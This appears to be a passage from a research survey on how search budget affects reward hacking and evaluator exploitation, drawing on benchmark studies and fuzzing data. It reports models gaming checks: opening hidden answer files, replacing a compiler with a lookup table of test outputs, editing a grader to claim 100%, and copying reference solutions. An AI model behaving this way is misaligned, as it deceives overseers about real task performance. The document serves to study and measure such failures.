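An exploit can take off long after it first appears. The lowest exposure of any exploit that took off in the main runs was 1.92, or one accepted exploit in about 133 responses. At that rate, the first one would probably have appeared within a training step or two. According to the fitted formula, exploitation would take off after about 144 steps, or 37,000 responses, so nearly all the waiting was for the exploit to spread. By contrast, in an evolutionary search with tournaments of two and a population of 50, a top-scoring exploit needs only about eight generations, or 400 evaluations, to take over.

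Evolution could be vulnerable to loopholes that are too rare to matter in reinforcement learning. The original model produced a non-answer about once in 9,200 responses. A training run has 76,800 responses, so it should contain about eight non-answers, too few for exploitation to become common. In an evolutionary search with the same number of evaluations, any one of those eight could become a parent if the evaluator accepted it.

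The exploit would still have to be selected. These judges only accept or reject, so an accepted non-answer scores the same as a correct solution. On a hard problem, the population may contain no correct solution to compete with it, which suggests that difficulty would matter in evolution too. If the evaluator gives a graded score, as in transaction scheduling, a severe exploit can outscore every valid candidate and spread even on an easy task.

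Reinforcement learning also changes the model, so an exploit learned on one problem carries over to others. An ordinary evolutionary run leaves the model unchanged, so the next run has to discover the exploit again. Evolution may need fewer successes within a run but benefit less from them in later runs.

### Making a loophole harder to find

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied how hard a planted loophole was to exploit. A language model played text games and could browse a simulated file system. In Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, the researchers put the answer in a file and recorded an exploit whenever the model opened it. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next three, the model had to search among other files and in deeper folders. The fifth added more decoys, and the sixth encrypted the answer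 and stored the key elsewhere.

Each of five models made 30 attempts at each level, and the exploit rate fell as the file became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file every time when they knew where it was and never at any other level, so these six levels show no gradual change for either model. A result of 0 in 30 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

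Roth and colleagues also ran 20 sessions with each of three models. In each session, the model played ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. This experiment comes closest to a discovery curve for a planted loophole, although its budget is measured in games rather than evaluations. Models often played several games before first opening the file, but after that they almost always opened it again.

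Because of this repetition, the share of games with an exploit can rise steeply even if the rate of discovery never increases. Suppose a model that has not yet used an exploit has a 10% chance of finding one in each game, and repeats it in every later game. The share of sessions with an exploit then rises from 10% in the first game to 65% in the tenth. Memory has the same effect here as copying exploits does in an evolutionary population.

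### Harder tasks, longer chains and more reasoning

In another experiment, Roth and colleagues kept the loopholes the same but made the games harder. For example, they reduced the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two and added disks to the Tower of Hanoi. For most models and games, the exploit rate rose with difficulty.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found the same with more realistic work, such as searching server logs and speeding up programs. The shortcuts were of known types and fixed rules detected them, but Thaman did not plant them. They came from common practices such as keeping grading information in a folder that the model can read. The hard versions of the tasks had more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. All 13 models used shortcuts more often on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude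 Sonnet 4.5. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

Honest improvement usually gets harder as an evolutionary search goes on, because each new program has to beat a better one. If language models turn to shortcuts when honest progress is difficult, the discovery hazard could rise late in a run. None of these experiments tests that, and the models in them worked on a fixed task without an evolving population.

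Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which each step needs the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or dipped slightly. Some increase is expected because longer chains offer more opportunities for exploits. But if every step carried the same risk, the rate should have kept rising, from the average of 8.1% for five steps to about 11% for seven.

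Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one graded on data that the model cannot check itself. If so, the jump reflects a change in the task rather than the length of the work. The sample is also small, with five chains per model at each length, so 8.1% across all 13 models is about five chains.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) varied how long models reason before they act. Each of their eight settings includes a known way to cheat. In one, a programming problem comes with a test whose expected result is wrong, so a program that passes every test must be an exploit. Overall, all six models cheated more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. For every model, more reasoning reduced cheating in at least one setting.

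This weak effect comes from varying how much reasoning models do when they are used, although that paper's summary calls the variable "RL reasoning budget", which could suggest the amount of reinforcement learning. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limits were 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning itself had a larger effect. In four pairs of models, the version with more reinforcement learning cheated more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. These comparisons are between finished models, so they do not show whether the exploit rate rose steadily during training.

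Reasoning for longer also differs from searching for longer, because no evaluator scores the many ideas a model may consider before it submits an answer, and no selection step copies the best ones. A weak effect of reasoning tokens is therefore little evidence of how more generations would affect the result. This difference is another reason to count tokens as well as evaluations.

### How far known loopholes resemble accidental ones

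Planted loopholes are often far easier to find than accidental ones. In Ray's trials, about three of every four responses exploited a planted loophole. Oved and colleagues reported an accidental loophole in transaction scheduling that produced three winning exploits in 24,000 proposals. The gap is very large even if the audit missed many milder exploits. If an experiment used only easy loopholes, the run-level exploit rate would reach 100% almost at once, wrongly suggesting that budget hardly matters.

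Screening existing tasks for accidental loopholes only partly solves this. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) took 1,860 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal and told models to look for ways to pass the verifier without doing the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round of checks, it confirmed 331 of them (18%) as exploitable. The first round averaged only about 21 trials per task. With 21 trials, a model that had a 1% chance of finding a loophole in each one would miss it about four times in five. The resulting set of loopholes is more natural than a planted set but still favours those that are easy to find.

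SocioHack's historical loopholes have the advantage that nobody designed them for an experiment. However, people eventually noticed all of them, and the amendments that closed them are public. The models may have read about them in training, in which case recall partly measures memory. Liu and colleagues report that one run proposed fixes for drug patents in roughly the order of the real reforms, and then proposed some that lawmakers have not yet passed, but those proposals are public too. Rewriting the historical regulations as fiction would have been a better test of memory, but Liu and colleagues did this only with the synthetic ones.

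Changing the story raised the recall of best-of-N sampling from 44% to 61%, although the rewards and the loopholes stayed the same. It also changed which method ranked first. The discovery rate for a planted loophole therefore depends partly on the story around it, and even a ranking of search methods may not carry over to another setting.

Some planted loopholes test a model's willingness to cheat more than its ability to find an exploit. Opening an answer file, for example, is a deliberate act. In the benchmark by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never opened one, but it exploited planted bugs in the game's code in 28% of sessions. An evolutionary search can find an exploit without a deliberate act, as it did when a few missing characters let programs keep a language model's entire working memory.

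Experiments with known loopholes are most convincing as tests of whether a search can find an exploit and whether the experimenter would notice it. They are much less reliable for estimating how often accidental exploits occur. The biggest gap in what they show about the effect of budget is that none of these experiments controlled how many separate edits an exploit needs or whether the intermediate steps raise the score. In theory, those two features largely determine whether a longer evolutionary run does better than many short ones.

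## Experiments that check the score against a hidden test

A hidden test can catch exploits that nobody has listed, because it measures how well a candidate actually does the task. The experimenter sets aside a second, better measure of the task and lets the search optimize only the visible score. Afterwards, the experimenter runs the hidden test on the candidate that was leading at each budget. The gap between the visible score and the hidden test result measures how severe the exploitation is, and plotting that gap against budget shows whether the leading candidates become more overrated as the search continues.

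The experimenter has to plot the hidden score alongside the gap between visible and hidden scores, because a program can improve even as the gap widens. Suppose the leading program passes 50% of the visible tests and 45% of the hidden ones after 10 steps, then 100% and 60% after 100 steps. The gap has grown from 5 points to 40, but the program has still improved. If the hidden score then falls to 30%, the extra search has made the program worse.

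### Thirty programming tasks with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a data format parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

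A coding agent writes each version of the program, and an outer loop decides which version the agent works on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three such loops:

- AIDE keeps a tree of versions and builds on the most promising one, which makes it the closest of the three to evolutionary search.
- Autoresearch makes one chain of revisions and keeps the best version so far.
- Linear also makes one chain but returns the last version, whatever its score.

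Across about 2,000 runs with several models, nearly all agents came close to passing every visible test. At each search step, the researchers measured the average gap in the middle half of the runs and the gap at the 90th percentile. The average gap never disappeared. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code started with a smaller average gap than the open-source agent OpenCode, but theirs rose clearly in later steps. The average gap also rose late under AIDE and Linear, and stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout and often grew.

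The gap rose late under Linear even though Linear does not select versions by score. The agent still sees the visible tests and revises the program to pass them, which is apparently enough to widen the gap. No loop produced the largest final gap for every agent. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three loops, Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE.

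In one run, selection made the result worse. The task was to write a C compiler. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

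### Figures for 10 and 100 steps

In an earlier study, included as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues measured this trend on tasks to speed up 43 GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden test was the training speed of a whole model that used it. The team counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel beat the original on the visible score but did not speed up training. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that improved on the hidden test grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

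This increase is smaller than it would be if every task had the same fixed chance per step of producing its first misleading result. In that case, 26.4% after 10 steps would become about 95% after 100. The slower growth could be because some tasks are more vulnerable than others. A task can also leave the count if the search later finds a real improvement. Misleading results were more common at the larger budget, but these figures are not evidence that the search became better at finding them.

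The definition also inflates the count. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only 0.5%, which measurement noise can easily hide. The study would then count a real improvement as hacking. A search that has not yet achieved a visible speedup cannot count as hacking, so the share has to start low.

On a second set of ten algorithm problems, the visible score covered only some of the test cases, and 46.8% of results improved on those cases without improving on the full set. The figure for the kernels was 73.8%. This is higher than the 57.8% for step 100, although every run lasted 100 steps, so the two figures were presumably calculated differently.

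### What else the gap measures

A program can fail hidden tests simply because it is unfinished. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not share information. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare, while failures to combine features were common. The average gap can therefore be large even when there are few deliberate exploits.

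The results for different models also suggest that incompetence accounts for much of the gap. Weaker models had larger gaps because they did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. Ishibashi and colleagues counted exploits directly in circle packing and found the opposite pattern, with only the stronger model producing any. The two results need not conflict, since a weak model can leave a program unfinished without finding any loophole.

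One experiment partly separates a lack of feedback from a lack of skill. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the hidden set the same. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could combine features once the visible tests covered the combinations. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The combinations in those tasks may be hard to program.

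Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler outside the experiment, under human supervision and using a different set of tests. This compiler passed 97.8% of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Overfitting to the visible tests cannot explain the gap, because no search had optimized the compiler against them. Most of its failures were invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting. AIDE runs on the same task had a median gap of 55 points, some of which probably reflects what the hidden tests cover rather than anything the search did.

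The gap also tends to grow early in a search simply because programs start to work. A program that does not run passes neither set of tests, so its gap is zero. The gap grows with task size too. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, but a longer program has more parts that can fail to fit together. This trend is weak evidence about what happens when one task gets a longer search.

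The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, so they have an interest in how it compares with the other loops. But the published results do little to promote AIDE, since the worst exploit they describe came from an AIDE run.

### A dose-response curve for learned scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the precedent for plotting true performance against the amount of optimization. It examines what happens when a language model's answers are optimized against a reward model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for the true goal. It labelled the data for training smaller proxy models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized answers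 against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

They measured the dose by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on the number of samples:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

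Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The fitted values of both depended on the method and the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000, then checked it against new samples of up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

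The dose d grows slowly with the number of samples, from about 2.4 at 1,000 samples to about 3.2 at 60,000. If the gold score peaks at d = 2, the best number of samples is about 150, but it would take about 24 million to lose the whole gain. An experiment that covers only a small range of budgets could easily miss the decline after the peak. The data that Gui and colleagues examined have 32 answers per question, which corresponds to a d of about 1.6, so it is not surprising that declines are rare in those data.

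A curve in terms of d does not transfer directly to evolutionary search. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the distribution much further than best-of-n does for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, while reinforcement learning starts each step from the result of the last. Evolution also builds on its earlier results, so the best-of-n formula may not describe it well. The curves from Gao and colleagues are also smooth because they average scores over many prompts. A single run against an evaluator with a few loopholes could instead look fine for a thousand steps and then drop suddenly, as happened with the C compiler.

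Later work extended the curves without settling how far they generalize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but gave no explicit law for its effect. More data improved the proxies and reduced the damage from optimizing against them.

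### Sampling until a test passes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated sampling against faulty tests. A language model writes programs independently until one passes the visible tests. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems whose original tests leave many cases unchecked. The hidden tests came from extended versions of both collections.

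More samples cannot raise accuracy beyond a fixed limit. Suppose that on some task, 10% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the visible tests. A bigger search budget makes it more likely that some program passes, but the first one to pass still has only a two in three chance of being correct.

Across several tasks, the share of accepted programs that are wrong can grow with the budget even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose half the samples on an easy task are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, while on a hard task 1% are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. With one sample per task, about 9% of accepted programs are wrong on average. With unlimited samples, both tasks end with an accepted program, which is wrong 2% of the time on the easy task and 80% of the time on the hard one, or 41% overall. A rising share of wrong accepted programs across a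 benchmark therefore doesn't prove that longer searches become better at exploiting the tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop sampling. They drew 200 samples per problem and counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong one that passed as a loss of 0 to 8. When the loss was above 0, the best limit was often below 10 attempts, even if computing was free. With a weak model and a large enough loss, it was best to make no attempts at all.

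In their data, programs that passed the visible tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Both can be true because the first result is a share of passing programs and the second is a share of wrong ones. Suppose a strong model writes 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, 3 of which pass, while a weak model writes 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, 8 of which pass. The strong model's wrong programs pass 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the weak model's. But 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 29% of the weak model's.

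A wrong program can pass without any sign of cheating. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning tests that accept wrong programs, describes wrong solutions that "read as honest attempts". A hidden test counts these solutions together with deliberate exploits, which helps measure how severe the problem is but makes it harder to explain.

### Repairs that pass the tests and are wrong

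Automated program repair has faced this problem for more than a decade. Repair tools such as GenProg vary a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. GenProg, an evolutionary system, made a sorting program pass its tests by having it return an empty list. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies that first checked such patches carefully.

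Qi and colleagues (2015) reran archived patches. Some failed to produce the intended test results, and others passed the tests but broke the program. Flaws in the evaluators were partly responsible. In one setup, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter was also used in checking its own test results.

Smith and colleagues (2015) used one set of tests to guide the repair and kept an independent set for checking the patches afterwards. On the small programs they studied, patches guided by stronger tests did better on the independent set. Patches written by novice programmers also overfitted, so the problem is not limited to automated search.

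Long and Rinard (2016) come closest to addressing budget. They studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, and varied the range of edits they could consider. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a tool accepted an early passing patch, allowing it more kinds of edit led to fewer correct repairs. For example, if a tool tries patches in random order and stops at the first that passes, with one correct patch and 100 wrong ones that pass, it returns the correct patch in 1 of 101 searches on average. If a wider range of edits adds 900 more wrong patches that pass and no correct ones, the rate falls to 1 in 1,001. These experiments enlarged the space of possible patches, which is different from giving the same search more evaluations.

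Researchers have since applied similar checks to patches written by language models. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. The model saw the bug report, the tests that a fix had to pass and the start of the reference fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch on further inputs and counted a task as hackable if a patch behaved differently from the reference fix. With Claude Sonnet 4, 11 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs.

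Those three runs show roughly how much repeated attempts add. They found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, for a total of 35 different ones. If all 49 tasks had been equally vulnerable, three runs should have found about 45. The counts imply that the attacker hacked 21 tasks in every run and 14 in none. Most of the variation was therefore between tasks, and repeating the attack added only about seven tasks.

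These rates come from a model that could see the tests and was trying to cheat. Some of the differences from the reference may also be harmless. The stronger attacker's patch differed from the reference on an input described in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks.

Ordinary repairs looked better. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and ended up in the training data for a coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the task description mentioned. A language model reviewed those patches and judged 6.9% of the full set to be wrong fixes. In two reviews by different models, both judged 6.4% of the full set wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. One of these patches detected the random numbers in the test and looked up the answers in a table. Among 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another benchmark,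 the model reviewer judged only 12 to be wrong.

Other checks give much higher rates. TestJack, which Rajan cites, writes new tests for requirements that a passing program may violate. It rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. The rates range from under 1% to over a third because the benchmarks, agents and standards for calling a program wrong differ, so the range is not evidence of a trend over time or with model strength.

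The hidden test can be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. In 1,091 tasks, nearly half, the tests rejected a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference in some detail. At least one of two auditing models upheld each of these findings, and both upheld 963. If a hidden test has this fault, a program that doesn't exploit the score can still show a large gap between its score and its hidden test result.

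A hidden test can also miss an exploit if the answers are available elsewhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a model that copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. After the benchmark's maintainers blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The copied solutions passed because they were correct, so no set of tests could have distinguished them from the model's own work.

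### Evolutionary searches with hidden tests

Two studies applied hidden tests to evolutionary search itself. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent. The agents had to complete missing code in real software projects so that it worked and resisted a known attack. Each search could use 30 tasks, and two sets of 30 tasks were kept hidden, one with the same kinds of crash and one with new kinds. The table shows the increase in the share of tasks with secure code over the original harness, in percentage points.

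| Search method | Search tasks | Hidden tasks, familiar crashes | Hidden tasks, new crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-harness, scored on function only | +3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 |
| Meta-harness, scored on security only | +13.3 | 0 | +3.3 |
| Meta-harness, scored on both | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, scored on both | +20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmony Harness, scored on both | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

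With 30 tasks, one task is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little even when averaged over three runs. Larger differences are more likely to be real. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20 points on the search tasks but nothing on either hidden set, because several of its programs had built-in assumptions about the kinds of crash in the search tasks. One such assumption was that every bug was an out-of-bounds read in one type of text decoding. Harmony Harness, the team's own method, includes a step that looks for such assumptions and removes them. It kept more than half of its gain on both hidden sets.

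Yu and colleagues report hidden-test results for each generation of one version of their method. The original harness produced working, secure code on 50.0% of the hidden tasks with familiar crashes, and the best harnesses of the next three generations reached 56.7%, 60.0% and 66.7%. On new kinds of crash, the original harness scored 36.7%, and the later ones scored 43.3%, 56.7% and 46.7%. The final drop resembles overoptimization, but it amounts to three tasks out of 30, and the results cover only three generations after the original.

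Another variant scored 100% on function, security and both combined on its 30 search tasks, while the original harness scored 46.7% on the combined measure. The search had shown the model the grader's raw error messages and accepted any new harness that worked on at least as many tasks as its parent. The researchers inspected the code this harness produced and found that it was not secure. Because this finding comes from inspection rather than a hidden-test score, the size of the overstatement is unclear. The variant had no access to the grading files. In a separate trial where the agent did have access, it edited the grader directly and again reported 100% on every measure.

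*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case. The team used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One run evaluated about 2,500 designs. In the final tests, the weighted error rate was 3.53% for the type of probe the search started from, 2.87% for a design from early in the run and 2.53% for one from the end. More search produced better probes, but the improvement was smaller in the final tests than on the search's own score.

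Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise. Training a probe involves random choices, and the search favoured designs that had been lucky, especially during a large early drop in the measured error. They reduced the problem by training each design several times. The search score also weighted the types of error differently from the final test, which may have contributed to the gap. The gap in this run is mostly due to the selection of lucky designs (the optimizer's curse) or the difference in weighting, and there is no sign of a loophole.

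The same team did find a real exploit when it used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts for attacking a language model. Some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a success. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing response as a failure. They usually started with a small run, compared its score with measures that the search did not optimize, fixed the evaluator and only then ran a larger search. As in the mathematicians' AlphaEvolve experiments, comparing small and large runs would not show the effect of budget alone, because the evaluator also changed between them.

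## Bug discovery curves from evolutionary fuzzing

A fair comparison of small and large searches needs a fixed evaluator and a log of everything each search found. Experiments on exploits rarely have both, but software testers have kept such logs for years while fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. The most common kind, coverage-guided fuzzing, is an evolutionary search over inputs, and its users routinely record how long each search ran and which bugs it found.

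Two popular tools are AFL and libFuzzer, which Kelly, Treude and Murray (2019), in *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases*, describe as genetic algorithms. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, set out AFL's loop in detail:

1. AFL picks a parent from a queue of stored inputs, called seeds, favouring seeds that are small and run fast.
2. It decides how many altered copies to make. Seeds that cover more code get more copies.
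3. It makes the copies by flipping bits, changing numbers or splicing two seeds together.
4. It runs the program on each copy and records which parts of the code the program executes.
5. It adds any copy that reaches new code to the queue. Copies that crash the program go into a separate list.

The reward in this search is new coverage. Crashes are what the tester wants, but a crashing input does not become a parent.

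As with exploits, testers have to remove duplicates before counting bugs. Kelly and colleagues compared three methods in ten-hour tests of a module for connected vehicles. The most productive method found about 210,000 inputs that triggered a bug, but together they triggered only about 94 distinct bugs.

### The exponential cost of new bugs

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used logs from more than four years of processor time to study how many more bugs a tester would find with more machines.

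| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 with known vulnerabilities | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours, or 90 days for one program | 10 |

The researchers simulated the extra machines. To represent eight machines, they divided every time in the log of a one-machine run by eight, as if a single search ran eight times as fast and lost no time to coordination. A simulated 45-minute search on eight machines is therefore a six-hour search on one.

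On the programs with known vulnerabilities, each doubling of the number of machines increased the number of vulnerabilities found by a roughly equal amount. For one-minute searches on up to 256 machines, a linear fit to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 98.6% of the variation. Code coverage mostly grew in the same way or more slowly. A linear increase in new bugs therefore requires an exponential increase in machines. If each doubling reveals one more bug, finding ten more bugs takes about a thousand times as many machines.

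Finding the same bugs sooner takes far less extra computing power than finding new ones, because doubling the number of machines halves the time. With 512 machines, libFuzzer would make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs crash in under a minute instead of almost six hours. This speedup is calculated by dividing 5 hours 55 minutes by 512, which gives 42 seconds, so the data could not have contradicted it. The slowdown in discoveries over time, however, is an empirical finding.

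Böhme and Falk attribute the slowdown to some bugs being harder to find than others. If some bugs are twice as rare as the easiest, others four times as rare, and so on, each doubling of the budget brings the next group within reach. The three loopholes in the earlier probability example, each a hundred times rarer than the one before, produce the same logarithmic growth. The result does not hold if there is only one bug or if all bugs are equally hard to find.

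Some individual programs departed far from the straight line. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than 8 did. For libxml2, a library that reads structured text files, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the search. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two straight stretches instead of one, so extrapolating from the first would have given wrong predictions for the second.

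How bug discovery scales with effort also depends on who or what is searching. In Lohn and Jackson's model, the discovery rate falls as n^(−a), and logarithmic growth is the case a = 1. Their estimate of a = 0.4 for human bug hunters implies that each doubling of effort raises the total by about 52%, which is far better than one more bug.

A language model may slow the decline. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes an evolutionary fuzzer that uses a language model to test compilers. Over 24 hours, it kept finding distinct failures in GCC, a widely used compiler, while Fuzz4All, another fuzzer that uses a language model, levelled off earlier. A language model alone therefore does not keep the curve rising. FunFuzz's evolutionary loop may explain the difference, but the tools also differ in other ways.

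### Machines that share what they find

Zhou and colleagues challenged the result that bug discovery requires exponentially growing resources after finding that cooperating machines can do better than if they divided the work perfectly. Their system, UniFuzz (later renamed UltraFuzz), runs AFL on many processor cores with one shared queue of seeds. They compared it with AFL on a single core for the same number of core-hours, so 128 cores for one hour would count the same as one core for 128 hours. They tested 12 programs three times each and counted execution paths, the different routes that inputs take through the code.

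With 4 core-hours, UniFuzz found 1.09 times as many paths as the single core on average. With 128 core-hours, it found 1.28 times as many. At the largest budget, the ratio ranged from 0.93 to 1.89 across programs.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to how AFL rewards seeds. When a seed leads to a new path, AFL doubles the number of copies it makes from that seed. If two seeds could lead to the same path, a single core rewards only the one it tries first. Two cores working at the same time can both find the path, so both seeds get the extra copies. On one program, this doubling happened 1,501 times in UniFuzz and 544 times on the single core. UniFuzz also ran more inputs per core-hour on average, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

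This gain is compatible with new bugs requiring exponentially more computation. "Super-linear" here means better than one core given the same core-hours, not that finds grew faster than the budget. When the budget grew 32-fold, from 4 to 128 core-hours, the number of paths UniFuzz found grew only 1.3- to 4.6-fold, depending on the program. Böhme and Falk counted how many new finds a faster search adds, while Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of using the same budget.

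The results for one program, the font library FreeType, are a better challenge to logarithmic growth. With each doubling of the budget from 4 core-hours to 128, UniFuzz found 335, 336, 2,078, 2,957 and 4,620 additional paths. Under logarithmic growth, each doubling would have added roughly the same number. However, these are paths rather than bugs, and the paper gives crash counts only for the largest budget. Crash counts are also a poor guide to the number of distinct bugs. In one C++ library, UniFuzz recorded 689 "unique" crashes, but Zhou and colleagues list only seven vulnerabilities.

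In a small test by Böhme and Falk, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers with separate queues scaled hardly better than 32 fuzzers that did not use coverage. A shared queue did much better. The same number of evaluations can therefore find more in one connected search than in many isolated ones, at least when discoveries build on each other.

### A million short sessions

Some projects run fuzzers every day for years. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. This share first dropped below 5% at session 26, then stayed around a median of 2.19%, or about eight bug-finding sessions a year for a project with daily sessions.

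One would expect the early drop as a search uses up the easy bugs. The long, nearly level tail is harder to interpret because developers kept changing the programs. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier work in which 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing came from recent code changes. The tail may therefore reflect how fast developers add bugs, and be a poor guide to how many old ones a longer search would find. Exploit counts could show the same kind of tail if researchers keep editing the evaluator.

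Pooled coverage data can show a clear trend even when the typical project has none. Median coverage across all projects rose almost steadily with the number of sessions, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the median correlation within individual projects was only 0.006. Codebases grew, which pushed coverage down in some projects, and fewer projects contributed data at high session counts.

Testers who want to find as many bugs as possible have good reason to test many programs. Nikolić and Jain (2024, *Fuzzing at Scale*) ran two fuzzers for three days each on more than 5,000 Ubuntu programs and found 4,908 bugs in 675 of them. Their scheduler gave more time to programs where coverage was still growing. This is sensible for finding bugs, but it would spoil a measurement of scaling because each program's budget would depend on how its search was going.

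### Estimating the chance of something new

A discovery curve shows what a search has found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates what the search has yet to find, with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many insect species a sample has missed. It treats each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour, such as an execution path, as a species.

The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, called singletons, by the number of inputs:

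chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs and five kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input shows a new kind is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, which is about one new kind per 2,000 inputs. The reason is that the next input is like one removed from the log at random. The removed input's behaviour is missing from the rest of the log only if it appeared exactly once, which has a chance of 5 in 10,000. With only five such behaviours, the estimate is rough, and the true chance could plausibly be 0.02% or 0.12%.

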